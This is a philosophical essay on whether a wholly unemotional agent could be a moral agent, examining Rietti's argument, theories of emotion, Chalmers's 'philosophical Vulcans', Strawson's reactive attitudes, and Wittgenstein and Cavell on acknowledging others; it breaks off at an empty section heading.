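# Could a wholly unemotional agent be a moral agent?

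## The unemotional agent and the argument against it

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Most adult humans are moral agents, but infants are not, and on most views neither are dogs. Infants and dogs are still moral patients, which are beings whose treatment matters morally for their own sake, whether or not they are also agents. These definitions leave open whether a being could be an agent without being a patient.

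In her doctoral thesis (University of Edinburgh, 2003), Sophie Rietti discusses an apparent paradox about the place of emotion in moral agency. People who distrust emotion often worry that it spoils objectivity and rationality, and that it takes away autonomy, because someone in a rage or a panic seems less the author of her actions. Yet emotion also seems to motivate people to act well and to give them information they need. Having emotions may even be part of being a moral agent, in which case a being without them would not be one, however clever and well behaved it was.

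Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, traces the debate back to Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person must not only do the right thing at the right time and in the right manner, but also see what matters in the situation, which takes emotional as well as rational capacities. The Stoics wanted to eliminate emotion altogether, and Rietti, in *Responsibility for Others' Emotions* (2006), explains why they thought that merely limiting it would fail. On their view, emotions are connected, so that anyone who cares about the future is open to fear as well as desire. Emotions also tend to become excessive, and they are hard to reverse once a person has given in to them.

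Most claims about emotion and morality are local, meaning that they concern a particular judgement or motive. For example, someone who never feels embarrassed on another person's behalf may fail to notice that a joke at dinner has humiliated a guest. Local claims can also count against emotion. Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, points out that people have felt disgust at interracial marriage, and a person incapable of disgust would presumably judge better on that subject.

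The global claim is that an agent without any emotions has no moral agency at all. A bookkeeper with no emotions might repay every debt on time and never cheat anyone. If the global claim is true, others could judge him reliable or unreliable, but he would deserve no moral credit for his honesty, and nobody could properly blame him if he started embezzling.

Even if a lack of emotion impairs many kinds of moral judgement, it does not follow that an unemotional agent could not be a moral agent. Callous or obtuse people can make many bad moral judgements and still be answerable for them. To show that an agent without emotion lacks moral agency, one has to show that emotion is necessary for some capacity that every moral agent must have.

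### Rietti's argument

In the abstract of her thesis, Rietti proposes such a capacity, the ability to see others as moral agents. She relies there on what P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), called participant reactive attitudes, which are responses to people's good or ill will, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. She states the argument in only a few sentences, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction. The first premise in particular is an addition, since she does not spell out there how regarding others as agents bears on being one.

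1. A moral agent must be able to regard others as moral agents.
2. Regarding others as moral agents depends on being capable of participant reactive attitudes towards them.
3. An agent without emotion is not capable of participant reactive attitudes.
4. A moral agent without those attitudes would have to be the only moral agent in the world as it sees it, and this kind of solipsism is incoherent.
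5. So an agent without emotion is not a moral agent.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 supports premise 1, for anyone who doubts that a moral agent has to be able to recognise other moral agents. Premise 1 needs that support. Kurth describes an influential and much disputed proposal that being a morally responsible agent just is being someone who can be the target of reactive attitudes. This proposal is about whom others can resent, whereas Rietti's argument depends on who can feel resentment. It seems possible to accept the proposal and still think that a person who resents nobody can be a fitting target of other people's resentment.

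The word "solipsism" in Rietti's charge of incoherence probably owes something to Strawson, who imagines a "moral solipsist" who resents injuries to himself and feels guilty about the injuries he does, but is never indignant on anybody else's behalf. Such a man would think himself the only person with a general claim on human regard, and the only person on whom everyone else had such a claim. Strawson doubts that this is even conceptually possible. But the man is strange because he has some of the reactive attitudes fully developed and none of the others, whereas the unemotional agent lacks them all. Strawson's doubt therefore does not extend to the unemotional agent without further argument.

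Rietti's 2006 paper has a case that comes closer. The Stoics held that a person's flourishing depends only on what she controls, so a Stoic who is cruel to his neighbour damages only his own flourishing. His good behaviour towards her then becomes, in Rietti's phrase, "oddly detached" from her. An unemotional agent might likewise treat everybody impeccably just to keep its own record clean, and that does look like a sort of moral isolation. But the isolation comes from the Stoic theory of flourishing. A person who believes that cruelty harms its victim, and refrains for that reason, is not isolated in this way, and nothing so far shows that she must feel anything.

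People also hold some reactive attitudes towards themselves, such as guilt and remorse, and the unemotional agent lacks these too. If regarding anyone as a moral agent requires reactive attitudes, then the unemotional agent cannot regard itself as a moral agent any more than it can its neighbours. It sees a world with no moral agents in it, which is not solipsism. If it can instead recognise itself on unemotional grounds, such as knowing that it weighs reasons and acts on them, then a defender of the argument has to explain why it could not recognise other people on the same grounds. The word "solipsism" fits only if the agent can recognise itself but not others, and the argument as it stands gives no reason to think so.

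None of this refutes the global claim, which others have defended on different grounds. *Moral agency* (2017), another Edinburgh thesis, argues that emotion and rationality jointly constitute moral agency, without relying on reactive attitudes. It holds that people act for moral reasons when they act in the light of narratives they create and understand, and that understanding a narrative draws on emotional, conceptual and sensory capacities at once. Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, also treats affect as indispensable, because it gives a life meaning and shapes a person's relationships with others and with herself. If either is right, emotion is more fundamental to agency than Rietti's argument requires, because having moral reasons at all would involve emotion, even before other agents were considered.

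### What an emotion is

Whether Premise 3 is true depends on what an emotion is, though it looks like the safest of the premises because it is hard to see how something without emotion could resent anybody. Philosophers have at least three theories of what an emotion is.

According to the judgement theory, being angry with a friend is, roughly, judging that he has done wrong in a way that matters to one's own life. The Stoic account is the classic version of this theory. Rietti explains in the 2006 paper that, for Seneca, a person has at most an impulse, not an emotion proper, until they assent to a thought of this kind, and that this assent is voluntary.

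The standard difficulty for the judgement theory is that people have emotions they judge to be unwarranted. Kurth's example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet over the canyon, 4,000 feet above the floor. Some visitors know it is perfectly safe and are terrified anyway. Rietti makes the same point with phobias, and notes that the judgement theorist has to say either that the frightened person has a hidden judgement that contradicts the one she professes, or that the judging self is somehow divided. Rietti also objects that animals and small children seem to have emotions without the concepts that judgements require, and that grief, as David Pugmire argues, can fail for a long time to match what the bereaved person believes about the death.

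Feeling theorists identify emotion with felt experience instead, such as the heat of anger or the churning stomach of disgust. Within that experience, Kurth distinguishes arousal (from energised to deactivated), valence (from pleasant to unpleasant), and the bodily changes a person notices in herself. A feeling doesn't have to match a person's beliefs, so the Skywalk case isn't a problem for this view. But it is hard to explain on this view how anger can be about something. A racing heart isn't about a lie, and having a racing heart isn't enough for someone to resent a friend.

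Perceptual theorists try to explain how an emotion can be both a feeling and about something. On this view, fear presents a drop as dangerous much as sight presents a wall as white, and terror on the Skywalk is like a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is false. *Affective justification* (Harrison, 2021) defends a corresponding claim about knowledge, that emotional experience can justify evaluative belief. If so, a person's anger at a friend could be part of her evidence that he has wronged her. Rietti (2006) reaches a roughly similar view, that emotions are a distinct form of cognition or perception, perhaps one of a kind, and connect only imperfectly with the rest of a person's thinking.

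The dilemma that Rietti poses in the thesis draws on these theories. If emotions are just beliefs about value, they are respectable, since a belief can be true or false and a person can have good or bad grounds for it, but they are also redundant. If resentment is the belief that someone has wronged me and that this matters, then any being capable of the belief is capable of resentment, and resentment adds nothing to moral agency beyond what the belief contributes. The supposedly unemotional bookkeeper would have emotions after all, provided he can think that a client has treated him badly and that it matters. Premise 3 would hold only of beings that cannot make evaluative judgements, and we can doubt that those are moral agents without a theory of emotion.

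If, on the other hand, the feeling is essential, premise 3 is secure for any agent that feels nothing, but premise 2 becomes hard to explain. It is unclear what the feeling adds to the judgement that would make it necessary for even regarding the friend as a moral agent.

Rietti answers that belief may play a large part in emotion, but that the feeling itself has at least a quasi-cognitive role, meaning that it functions somewhat like a belief or a perception. In reply to older worries about emotion, she argues that many faults blamed on emotion are faults of the people who feel it, and that if people were different, their emotions would be too. She also thinks the ideals that emotion supposedly threatens need revising and are in some tension with each other. She calls the result a McGuffin theory, after the film-maker's term for an object that everyone in the plot chases but whose own nature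 hardly matters. On this theory, trouble over emotion is mostly a sign of unsettled questions about moral agency. This conclusion is more cautious than one would expect from the charge of solipsism. The term "quasi-cognitive" also labels the role of feeling more than it explains how feeling could fill that role, and she needs that explanation to show that an agent without feeling would therefore fail to be a moral agent.

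### What "unemotional" takes away

The dilemma arises partly because "emotion" covers several things that might in principle exist separately. Felt emotion includes a conscious feeling. Functional emotion is a state that steers attention, preference and action as an emotion does, whether or not anyone feels it. *An Approach to the Theory of Emotion* (1986), a Cornell dissertation, gives a possible account of this influence, in which a person in an emotional state tends to be preoccupied with its object and to overrate that object by the standard of her own unemotional beliefs. Concern is a standing disposition to treat something as mattering, and it persists even when nothing happens to prompt it.

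Suppose a friend tells Ana he was ill on the night her exhibition opened, and she then sees a photograph of him at a party that night. She feels stung, keeps thinking about the photograph while she is trying to work, and stops taking his word about small things. She reacts this way because she cares about him and about honesty between them, as she did before he lied.

If she loses only the felt emotion, she feels no sting or heat, but her attention still goes back to the photograph, she still discounts what he tells her, and she may well call him to demand an explanation. He would have trouble telling the difference. She is not resentful on a theory that defines emotion as a feeling, but she is on a theory that defines it by its function. If she asked him for an apology, it would be odd to tell her that she was not really addressing him as someone answerable for what he did.

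Now take away the functional emotion too. The lie no longer grabs her. It goes into her picture of him along with his address and his taste in music. But she has kept her concern, so when she next has reason to think about the friendship she counts the lie as a serious matter, judges that he owes her an explanation, and asks for one. She will be slow, and she will probably miss things that an ordinary person would have caught at once. These are local losses, possibly large ones. It is not obvious that she has stopped being a moral agent. (One might also doubt that this version of Ana is stable. A concern that never directed her attention anywhere would be hard to tell from no concern, so some minimal functional states may have to come back in with it.)

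If Ana loses her concern as well, she is left with only information. She knows that he lied and can predict that other people would call it wrong. She could use the fact to embarrass him if she had a reason to, but she has no reason either to use it or to let it go. It is very hard to see this last version of Ana as a moral agent, because nothing she did could count as acting for a moral reason.

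The global claim is close to a truism if "unemotional" means having no concern for anything, but highly contentious if it means having no feelings. Much of its persuasiveness may come from readers picturing an Ana who does not care about anything, agreeing that she is not a moral agent, and then applying that conclusion to an Ana who has no feelings.

A defender of the claim can answer that the inference from not feeling to not caring is legitimate, since caring without feeling is impossible. Kant seems to have considered a similar view. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers cites a passage from Kant's lectures on metaphysics about rational beings without the faculty of pleasure and displeasure. Such beings would know every object without being moved by any, and "everything would be the same to them". Some recent philosophers hold that to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel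 pleasure at getting it or at the prospect of getting it.

Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things without feeling anything, and that neuroscientists distinguish a system for "wanting" from a system for "liking", either of which can operate without the other. This reply has some force, but its examples come from creatures that have plenty of feeling at other times, so they don't quite show that a creature could want things without ever having felt anything. Chalmers thinks such a creature is possible because it is hard to see why it wouldn't be, which is a reasonable argument but not a demonstration.

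### Vulcans and zombies

Chalmers calls such a creature a philosophical Vulcan, a conscious being that perceives, thinks and acts but has no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans there do not meet the definition, because they have emotions they have learned to control and go through bouts of wild feeling every few years. Philosophical Vulcans show no anger or joy, but they can have goals that they pursue because they judge them important, such as advancing science or helping those around them. In the terms used for Ana, they have no felt emotion, not much functional emotion, and apparently some concern. Chalmers allows that "caring" could be defined so that only a being with feelings can do it, but he thinks Vulcans would still value things.

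Chalmers argues that Vulcans are moral patients. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five to save one ordinary human. Neither judgement settles whether a Vulcan could be a moral agent, since a being can matter a great deal without being responsible for anything, as is true of infants. But one of his arguments can be adapted to agency. He asks how, if people with real but extremely faint feelings matter as much as anyone, the tiny step down to no feeling at all could make a huge moral difference. Similarly, if a person with very faint feelings is fully responsible for breaking a promise, one can ask why the step to no feeling should remove her responsibility entirely.

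A defender of the global claim can reply that some capacities have a threshold. Even a person with extremely dim sight can see something, which a blind person cannot. If feeling gives access to moral reasons as sight gives access to colours, then having no feeling really is different from having almost none. This reply depends on the perceptual theory, or on another theory that gives feeling the same role, so it will not persuade someone who thinks a moral agent could find out what matters by other means.

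A zombie, in the philosopher's sense, is a being as much like a conscious creature as possible but without consciousness. Zombies and Vulcans both lack felt emotion but are otherwise nearly opposites. A zombie that duplicated Ana's functional states would brood over the photograph, in that its processing would keep returning to it, and would ring the friend in what sounded exactly like a temper. A Vulcan would be aware of the photograph but would do neither. Someone who thinks zombies cannot be moral agents may be reacting to their lack of consciousness, in which case Vulcans could still qualify. Someone who thinks emotion matters for its function might instead accept the zombie as a moral agent and exclude the Vulcan. The same distinction matters for Carissa Véliz's argument that algorithms are "moral zombies", because an algorithm that feels nothing might lack both emotion and consciousness,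 and it takes a further argument to show which of the two moral agency requires.

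## Strawson on resentment, relationships and detachment

Rietti's argument depends on the reactive attitudes, which Strawson introduced in a lecture about free will, not to explain what a moral agent is. He wanted to know whether people could deserve blame if determinism were true, meaning roughly that earlier causes fix everything, including human choices. The philosophers he called optimists weren't worried about determinism, because blame and punishment improve behaviour whether or not it is true. Pessimists replied that blame can be useful and still undeserved, and that nobody deserves it without a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but disagreed about what it was. He thought the optimists had described blame from the point of view of someone managing other people, and had forgotten what it is like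 to be involved with them.

### The trodden hand

Strawson starts from the commonplace that people mind very much what other people's actions show about their attitudes. To adapt his example, suppose Nora is kneeling on a station platform to pick up some papers when a man treads on her hand. It may hurt just as much if he was trying to help her as if he couldn't be bothered to walk round her, but she will resent the second in a way that she won't resent the first. Gratitude follows the same pattern. If the man happens to be standing where he stops the papers blowing away, Nora benefits, but she has no reason to be grateful unless he stood there for her sake.

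Strawson thinks both reactions rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard. Nora expects more of it from her brother than from a stranger, but she expects even a stranger to care whether he steps on her hand. Later in the lecture, Strawson says that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." On this view, Nora's readiness to resent the man is her demand on him. She doesn't first accept a rule about hands and then separately get upset when someone breaks it. If that is right, an agent incapable of resentment, indignation and similar attitudes cannot demand goodwill from anybody, at least in Strawson's sense of "demand".

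Strawson doesn't mean that Nora has to be seething. He says that people who think an offender should be punished need not go through "indignant boilings", nor the offender "remorseful pangs". These are part of a continuum of attitudes and feelings, many of which are calm. But he never asks whether someone could have the whole range of attitudes without any feelings. He didn't need to, since the people he was describing have both.

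Nora's resentment is what Strawson calls a personal reactive attitude. A woman further down the platform who saw what happened may feel indignant on Nora's behalf, which is a vicarious attitude, and the man himself may feel guilty, which is a self-directed one. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson’s Ethical Naturalism*, covers all three with one formula, on which a reactive attitude is one person's reaction to what she takes to be the quality of a second person's will towards a third. The attitude is personal if the first and third are the same person, self-directed if the first and second are, and impersonal, or vicarious, if all three are different. The formula does not quite fit every case. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, points out that a mother can be grateful to someone who helped her son, which makes her gratitude impersonal, although gratitude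 is a stock example of a personal attitude. He also notes that one person can fill all three places, as when someone loathes himself for how he has treated himself.

### Excuses and exemptions

Suppose the man excuses himself by saying that somebody pushed him, that he hadn't seen her hand, or that he had to step there to stop a child falling onto the track. If Nora believes him, she has nothing to resent, but her other attitudes to him don't change. She still expects goodwill from him and now thinks he showed it, or at least didn't fail to. She can be grateful if he helps with the papers, and she would resent it if he then trod on her hand on purpose.

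Other pleas are about the man rather than what he did. He may have been under terrible strain, for example, or acting under hypnotic suggestion. Strawson discusses these cases only briefly, taking the phrase "he wasn't himself" more or less literally. He is more interested in people whose condition lasts. If the person who trod on Nora's hand is two years old, or is an adult living in a delusion in which the platform is a battlefield, her resentment tends to disappear, along with the whole demand it belonged to and the bystander's indignation. Philosophers now call these cases exemptions, though Hieronymi has come to think the label misleading. She prefers to say that the quality of the person's will stops "mattering", in the technical sense that nobody responds to it with reactive attitudes. It can still matter in other ways, for instance if the deluded man is hostile and Nora needs to get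 away from him. He also keeps his claim on her concern, and so is still a moral patient, as infants are.

Nora now takes what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards him. She thinks about how to calm him, treat him, restrain him or avoid him. She can fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but she can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Strawson says that this attitude may include repulsion, fear, pity and some kinds of love, but that it excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the sort of love that two adults feel for each other.

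An unemotional agent would differ from someone permanently in the objective stance, because that stance leaves room for some emotions. A nurse who pities a deluded patient and is a little afraid of him is in the objective stance. An agent with no emotion would lack her pity and fear as well as the resentment she has put aside. Such an agent also might not have to treat people as things to be managed. The unemotional bookkeeper could listen to a client's reasons for disputing a bill and change his mind because they were good, which looks like reasoning with her rather than pretending to. Strawson admits that he is working with "crude dichotomies", and his two stances may not cover every possible agent.

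### Why not everyone, always?

We can also take the objective stance towards sane adults. Nora might take it towards the rude man because she is too tired for a row, because she manages the station and wants to know why people walk where they do, or out of curiosity. Strawson calls this a resource, but thinks human beings can't use it for long. If the strain of dealing with someone is too great, they do something else, such as ending the relationship.

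The pessimist's worry is that determinism would oblige everyone to take the objective stance towards everyone else. Strawson replies that determinism doesn't excuse everyone, because it doesn't imply that nobody ever knows what he is doing or that every injury is an accident. It doesn't exempt everyone either, because exemptions are for the abnormal and the immature, and abnormality can't be the universal condition. People can also sometimes choose to take the objective stance towards normal adults, but Strawson finds it "practically inconceivable" that a theory could make them do so all the time and give up ordinary relationships, which involve being exposed to the reactive attitudes. If they could make that choice, he thinks it would be rational to base it on what human life would gain or lose, rather than on whether determinism is true.

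The second step is weaker than it looks. In *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, Russell objects that Strawson conflates abnormality with incapacity. Everybody could lack some capacity, for example after an epidemic, but it is contradictory to suppose that everybody is abnormal. So a particular incapacity must be what excludes someone from the demand for goodwill, and Strawson says little about which one. An unemotional agent would certainly be abnormal among humans, but that doesn't settle whether it would lack the relevant capacity.

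### Psychology, society or use

On the simplest reading, the claim that people can't do without the reactive attitudes is about human psychology. Gary Watson, whom Heyndels quotes, asks "So what if it's true?", since people might be unable to stop doing something they have no right to do. Russell distinguishes being liable to resentment from resenting a particular person. Suppose hidden manipulators controlled everyone's behaviour. People would still be liable to resentment, but each instance of it might be unjustified, and Russell finds it incredible that they would have to go on resenting others whom they judged not to deserve it. Strawson says that giving up the attitudes is inconceivable "for us as we are". Either way, we can infer very little from what humans can't give up about a being that never had these attitudes.

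Hieronymi thinks the claim is about what a society requires. People can live together only if they mostly follow some minimal rules against killing, theft and deceit. In human societies, on her reading of Strawson, those rules exist because people are ready to react to one another's ill will. Someone is outside the system if he is incapable of ordinary relationships, where "ordinary" means statistically ordinary. She imagines a society in which everybody is naturally as forgetful and uninhibited as people now are when fairly drunk. Its members would expect less of each other, rather than constantly making allowances as sober people do for drunks, and outbursts that are now insulting would be unremarkable. One objection is that this makes rude behaviour acceptable once enough people engage in it. Hieronymi answers that people also have ideals, such as equality, and can use them to criticise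 the standards their society has settled into.

If she is right, a human society needs most of its members to have reactive attitudes, but not necessarily all. The system will not collapse because one man on the platform resents nobody. The statistical test also makes exemption depend on who someone lives among, whereas the global claim is supposed to be about the agent, wherever it lives. An unemotional man might be exempt among humans, because he can't manage the relationships that are usual there, but not among others like himself.

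Hieronymi thinks that Strawson would not recognise a society as human if it relied only on surveillance and punishment, or on fear of the afterlife. But she thinks he would accept one whose reactive attitudes differed from ours, provided that something served the same function. We can imagine a society of people who feel nothing but who care whether others respect them, protest when they are slighted, and apologise when they slight others. They could be described as having unfelt reactive attitudes, or as having a substitute for reactive attitudes. Hieronymi's account gives no obvious reason to prefer either description, and only the second could help someone who wants to exclude such people from moral agency.

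On a third reading, which McGeer defends in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* and admits is a minority view, Strawson justifies the attitudes by their results. Her evidence includes his closing page, where he says that if some of our practices turn out not to regulate behaviour as we supposed, we may have good reason to drop or change them. But the attitudes have their good results only if people don't use them as tools. McGeer compares them to friendship, which makes the world better, but not if friends calculate how much good each favour will do before doing it. When Nora resents the man, she is treating him as someone who can understand what was wrong with treading on her and do better, rather than training him. Being treated that way helps people get better at both.

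For this to work, the man has to be able to respond. McGeer calls this ability "co-reactivity" and regards it as the bedrock of responsible agency. The man might apologise, and Nora might forgive him, which for Strawson means accepting that he has repudiated his earlier attitude and giving up her resentment. He might instead be indignant that she is making a fuss, but even that shows he has understood that she is judging him by a norm, which a two-year-old would not understand.

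McGeer comes closer than Hieronymi to saying that a responsible agent must have reactive attitudes, because the responses she has in mind are themselves reactive attitudes. Yet she describes responsible agents as justifying or reconsidering what they did, negotiating over its meaning, and working out what contrition, apology and reform they owe. An unemotional man who was concerned about other people could do all of this except, perhaps, be contrite. She also requires that such agents "care, or can be brought to care" about living up to the demand. This excludes someone without concern, but excluding someone who has concern but no feelings takes more argument. McGeer is also not much inclined to exclude people. She would hold even the murderer Robert Harris responsible, partly to develop moral capacities that his horrific childhood may have left barely developed. By that standard, if a calm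 explanation improved an unemotional man's understanding of what he had done to Nora, there would be a good reason to include him.

### The solipsist, the idiot and the saint

Strawson comes closest to discussing an agent with missing attitudes when he asks whether someone could have some of the three kinds without the others. His first case is the moral solipsist, who resents and feels guilty but is never indignant on anyone else's behalf. He doubts that such a man is possible because people who demand regard for themselves generally demand some of it for others too. He then asks whether we can imagine anyone else with one or two of the kinds fully developed and no trace of the rest. If we can, he says, we are imagining someone far below or far above common humanity, "a moral idiot or a saint".

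Strawson doesn't say which attitudes the idiot and the saint each have, but they are easy to guess. The idiot is presumably someone who is furious whenever anyone treads on him, but never feels guilty about treading on others and is unmoved when he sees it happen to a stranger. The saint might be a version of Nora who would be mortified to have trodden on this man, and indignant if he had trodden on somebody else, but who doesn't resent his treading on her.

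Earlier in the lecture, Strawson lists the moral idiot among those incapacitated for ordinary relationships, so the idiot is exempt, or partly so. But it would be absurd to exempt the saint. People admire her forbearance, and if she did something cruel they would blame her, perhaps more than they would blame anyone else. So a person can lack personal resentment entirely and still be a moral agent. If premise 2 of Rietti's argument means that regarding others as moral agents requires resentment in particular, the saint is a counterexample, since she plainly regards the man as answerable for what he does to other people.

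The saint has strong feelings of other kinds, so her case doesn't show that an agent could do without all feeling. The difference between her and the idiot seems to be that she feels guilt and he doesn't. But a man who never feels guilty about hurting people usually doesn't care about them either, so the example leaves open whether the lack of guilt or the lack of care disqualifies him.

Strawson asks in passing whether belief in determinism could destroy indignation while leaving resentment in place, and says this is perhaps even harder to imagine than the decay of both together. As human capacities, he says, these attitudes "stand or lapse together". This is one more reason not to use the solipsist, who has some of these attitudes but not others, to argue against an agent who has none.

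### Who has to have the attitudes?

Suppose, finally, that the man on the platform has never felt an emotion. He saw Nora's hand, knew that treading on it would hurt her, and had room to walk round, but trod on it to save two seconds. He has no excuse. He isn't a child or deluded, and he and everyone else can understand his purposes. He showed indifference to her, which is one of the things Strawson says people resent. Nearly everything in the lecture suggests that Nora's resentment is appropriate.

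One passage in Strawson supports the other side. Among the people towards whom we drop our demands, he includes, "perhaps", anyone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", which he glosses as lacking moral sense. If moral sense requires feeling guilt, an unemotional person would be exempt on that ground. But Strawson gives no argument for including such people, whom he lists after people with insane delusions and people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes. He also says that young children are not yet truly capable either of holding the attitudes or of being objects of them. That may suggest that the two capacities depend on each other, but abilities can develop at about the same age without being dependent, as talking and climbing stairs do.

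Strawson's account is mostly about who is a fit target of reactive attitudes, not about who can have them. R. Jay Wallace's development of the account, as Russell describes it, makes this distinction clear. For Wallace, to hold someone responsible is to be susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt if that person violates an obligation. To be responsible, a person must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control their behaviour in the light of them. So Nora needs to be susceptible to these emotions to hold the man who trod on her hand responsible, but he doesn't need to be susceptible to them to be responsible. Wallace may be wrong about that, but his view is consistent. He adds the two abilities because Strawson says so little about moral capacity.

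Strawson's later writing points the same way. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) discusses a 1995 reply in which Strawson concedes to Rajendra Prasad that one of his own 1962 arguments was either invalid or question-begging. He had listed the usual grounds for suspending the attitudes and shown that determinism implies none of them, but he had not shown that determinism could not itself be a further ground. The reply then lists the conditions for acting freely and responsibly. The agent must not have been overwhelmingly compelled, and must have had the resources and the opportunity to do otherwise, known what he was doing, been aware of other possibilities, and chosen in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences. The list does not mention reactive attitudes. One could try to include them under "attitudes (including moral attitudes)" or under mental resources, but Strawson's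 example of a mental resource is intelligence. The unemotional man on the platform seems to meet every condition.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

The gap might close if, as some of Strawson's followers think, the practice of holding people responsible comes first and somehow makes it true that a person is responsible. But people can be wrong about who is responsible. If everyone on the platform blames the man without noticing that someone had pushed him, they hold him responsible even though he isn't.

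A more careful version, as Cuypers formulates it, holds that a person is responsible for what he did exactly when some reactive attitude towards him would be fitting, and that he is responsible because it would be fitting. This allows for the mistake on the platform, since resenting a man who was pushed is not fitting. Cuypers contrasts this version with the "ledger" view, on which a person is responsible because the action belongs on his moral record, whatever anyone feels or ought to feel about it. A defender of the ledger view would say that Strawson has the explanation backwards, and that when Nora's resentment is fitting, it is fitting because the man is responsible.

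Heyndels and De Mesel reply differently. They say the practice sets the criteria for being responsible, but the facts determine whether a given person meets them. The people on the platform can therefore be wrong by their own standards. De Mesel also distinguishes the question of how the concept of responsibility works from the question of why human beings have it. He answers the first with a list of conditions like the one Strawson gave Prasad. His answer to the second is that human beings care about the quality of one another's wills, and express this in resentment, gratitude and guilt.

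Even if one of these replies is correct, it doesn't help the global claim much. The replies make responsibility depend on the attitudes of the people who hold an agent responsible, and the agent may not need to share those attitudes. Gardeners have the concept of a weed because some plants annoy them, but a weed doesn't have to be annoyed by anything. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because resentment is addressed to someone who is expected to understand it, and perhaps only a being with reactive attitudes of its own can do so.

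Plausibly, a fit target of resentment must be able to understand the demand for goodwill and live up to it. But the global claim also needs the premise that nobody can do so without being capable of reactive attitudes, or at least of guilt, and Strawson doesn't supply it. Paul Russell does add a condition of this kind, which he calls moral sense. Even if making a demand is being prone to the attitudes, as Strawson says, it doesn't follow that only those who are prone to them can understand one. Someone who has never minded noise can understand a neighbour's demand for quiet and turn the music down. If moral demands are different, it must be because of what there is to understand in them.

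Even granting that premise, one would have to show that the attitudes must be felt. Otherwise a man who admits his fault, makes it up to Nora and is more careful next time might have guilt in the functional sense, and so meet the condition without any feeling. Strawson's remark about boilings and pangs doesn't help show this, because it loosens the connection between the attitudes and strong feeling. The argument would also have to hold for agents quite unlike us, whereas Strawson is cautious even about other human cultures. He warns against treating the local forms of these attitudes as essential to morality, and says only that it is "doubtful" whether we could find a human society intelligible if it lacked them in every form.

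## Recognising others as moral agents

Regarding someone as a moral agent must involve more than believing that she has a mind. A con artist works out what his victim believes about him and which of her hopes he can use, and he may understand her better than her friends do, but he treats her as an object to manipulate. People can also predict a chess computer's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Rietti's second premise is that regarding someone as a moral agent depends on being capable of resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes. Wittgenstein, Honneth and Darwall each describe differently what the con artist's attitude lacks, and their accounts vary in how much emotion they require.

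### An attitude towards a soul

Wittgenstein thought it would be odd to tell someone that his own friend isn't an automaton, because in ordinary circumstances nobody could learn anything from it. He wrote that his attitude towards a friend was "an attitude towards a soul", and denied that he was merely of the opinion that the friend had one. Säätelä explains in *Human Beings and Automatons* that an opinion can be mistaken, and that someone can change it without changing much else about himself. The attitude shows in how a person reacts to people, for instance in seeing a grimace as pain instead of inferring pain from the movement of a face.

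A person can keep this attitude while holding a contrary opinion. Wittgenstein imagines learning in a physiology class that human beings are automatons, and says this wouldn't influence his attitude towards anyone. He also suggests trying to think of children in the street as mere automatons, and says that either the words will become meaningless or the thought will produce an uncanny feeling. Trächtler, whose book Weiberg (2024) reviews, argues that even pre-linguistic behaviour presupposes the attitude, so the attitude can hardly rest on a theory about other minds.

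An unemotional agent might be the reverse of the physiology student, with the right opinion but no attitude. Whether it lacks the attitude depends partly on how we read Wittgenstein's remark. *All Souls*, a chapter on this passage, notes that with a slight shift of emphasis Wittgenstein sounds like Dennett. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require emotion. On the more usual reading, the attitude is deeper than any opinion. Even then, Säätelä thinks it is not a psychological state but part of the grammar of the concept of a person, the rules for what it makes sense to say about people. If he is right, felt emotion isn't part of the attitude's definition.

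Functional emotion is harder to leave out. Suppose a child falls off a wall and a man starts towards her at once. He has the attitude, whatever he feels. If he instead considers the evidence that she is hurt and concludes that someone ought to help, he seems to have only the opinion, however quickly he reaches that conclusion. So an agent with concern but no functional emotion might not meet Wittgenstein's standard.

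However, Wittgenstein's standard is not one for recognising moral agents. People have an attitude towards a soul when they comfort a baby, and Nora has it towards the deluded man who thinks the station platform is a battlefield, but neither the baby nor the man is fully a moral agent. Someone could have this attitude towards every human being without ever treating any of them as answerable for anything.

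Norman Malcolm reported a lecture in which Wittgenstein described a tribe who believe their slaves are automatons, although the slaves speak their masters' language. When an injured slave screams, the masters are no more horrified than if a ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä doubts that we could describe such masters as open to moral criticism, because their reactions are so unlike ours. A defender of the global claim might welcome that, since it suggests that beings without the right reactions fall outside moral criticism. But the masters presumably react to one another in the usual way. Ignoring the slaves' screams looks like the worst thing about them, so it is hard to see why it should exempt them from blame.

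Stanley Cavell denied that real slave owners were like this. In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), he observes that a slave owner doesn't go to great lengths to convert his horses to Christianity. The owner knows that his slaves are human but withholds what Cavell calls acknowledgement. In an earlier essay, *Knowing and Acknowledging*, Cavell argued that another person's pain makes a claim on anyone who knows about it, and that ignoring the claim is a failure, such as callousness or exhaustion, that more information wouldn't fix. *Ways of (not) seeing* uses his related idea of "soul-blindness" to examine racism as a form of invisibility.

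Acknowledgement need not be warm. Suppose Ines, a client of the unemotional bookkeeper, tells him that her hands have become too painful to type up her receipts, and he says he'll accept handwritten ones from now on. He has acknowledged her pain. Cavell says that a person must do or reveal something in response, and the bookkeeper has done something, even if he had no feeling to reveal. He needed to care about her pain, in the sense of treating it as mattering, so Cavell's version seems to require little beyond concern.

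### Being looked through

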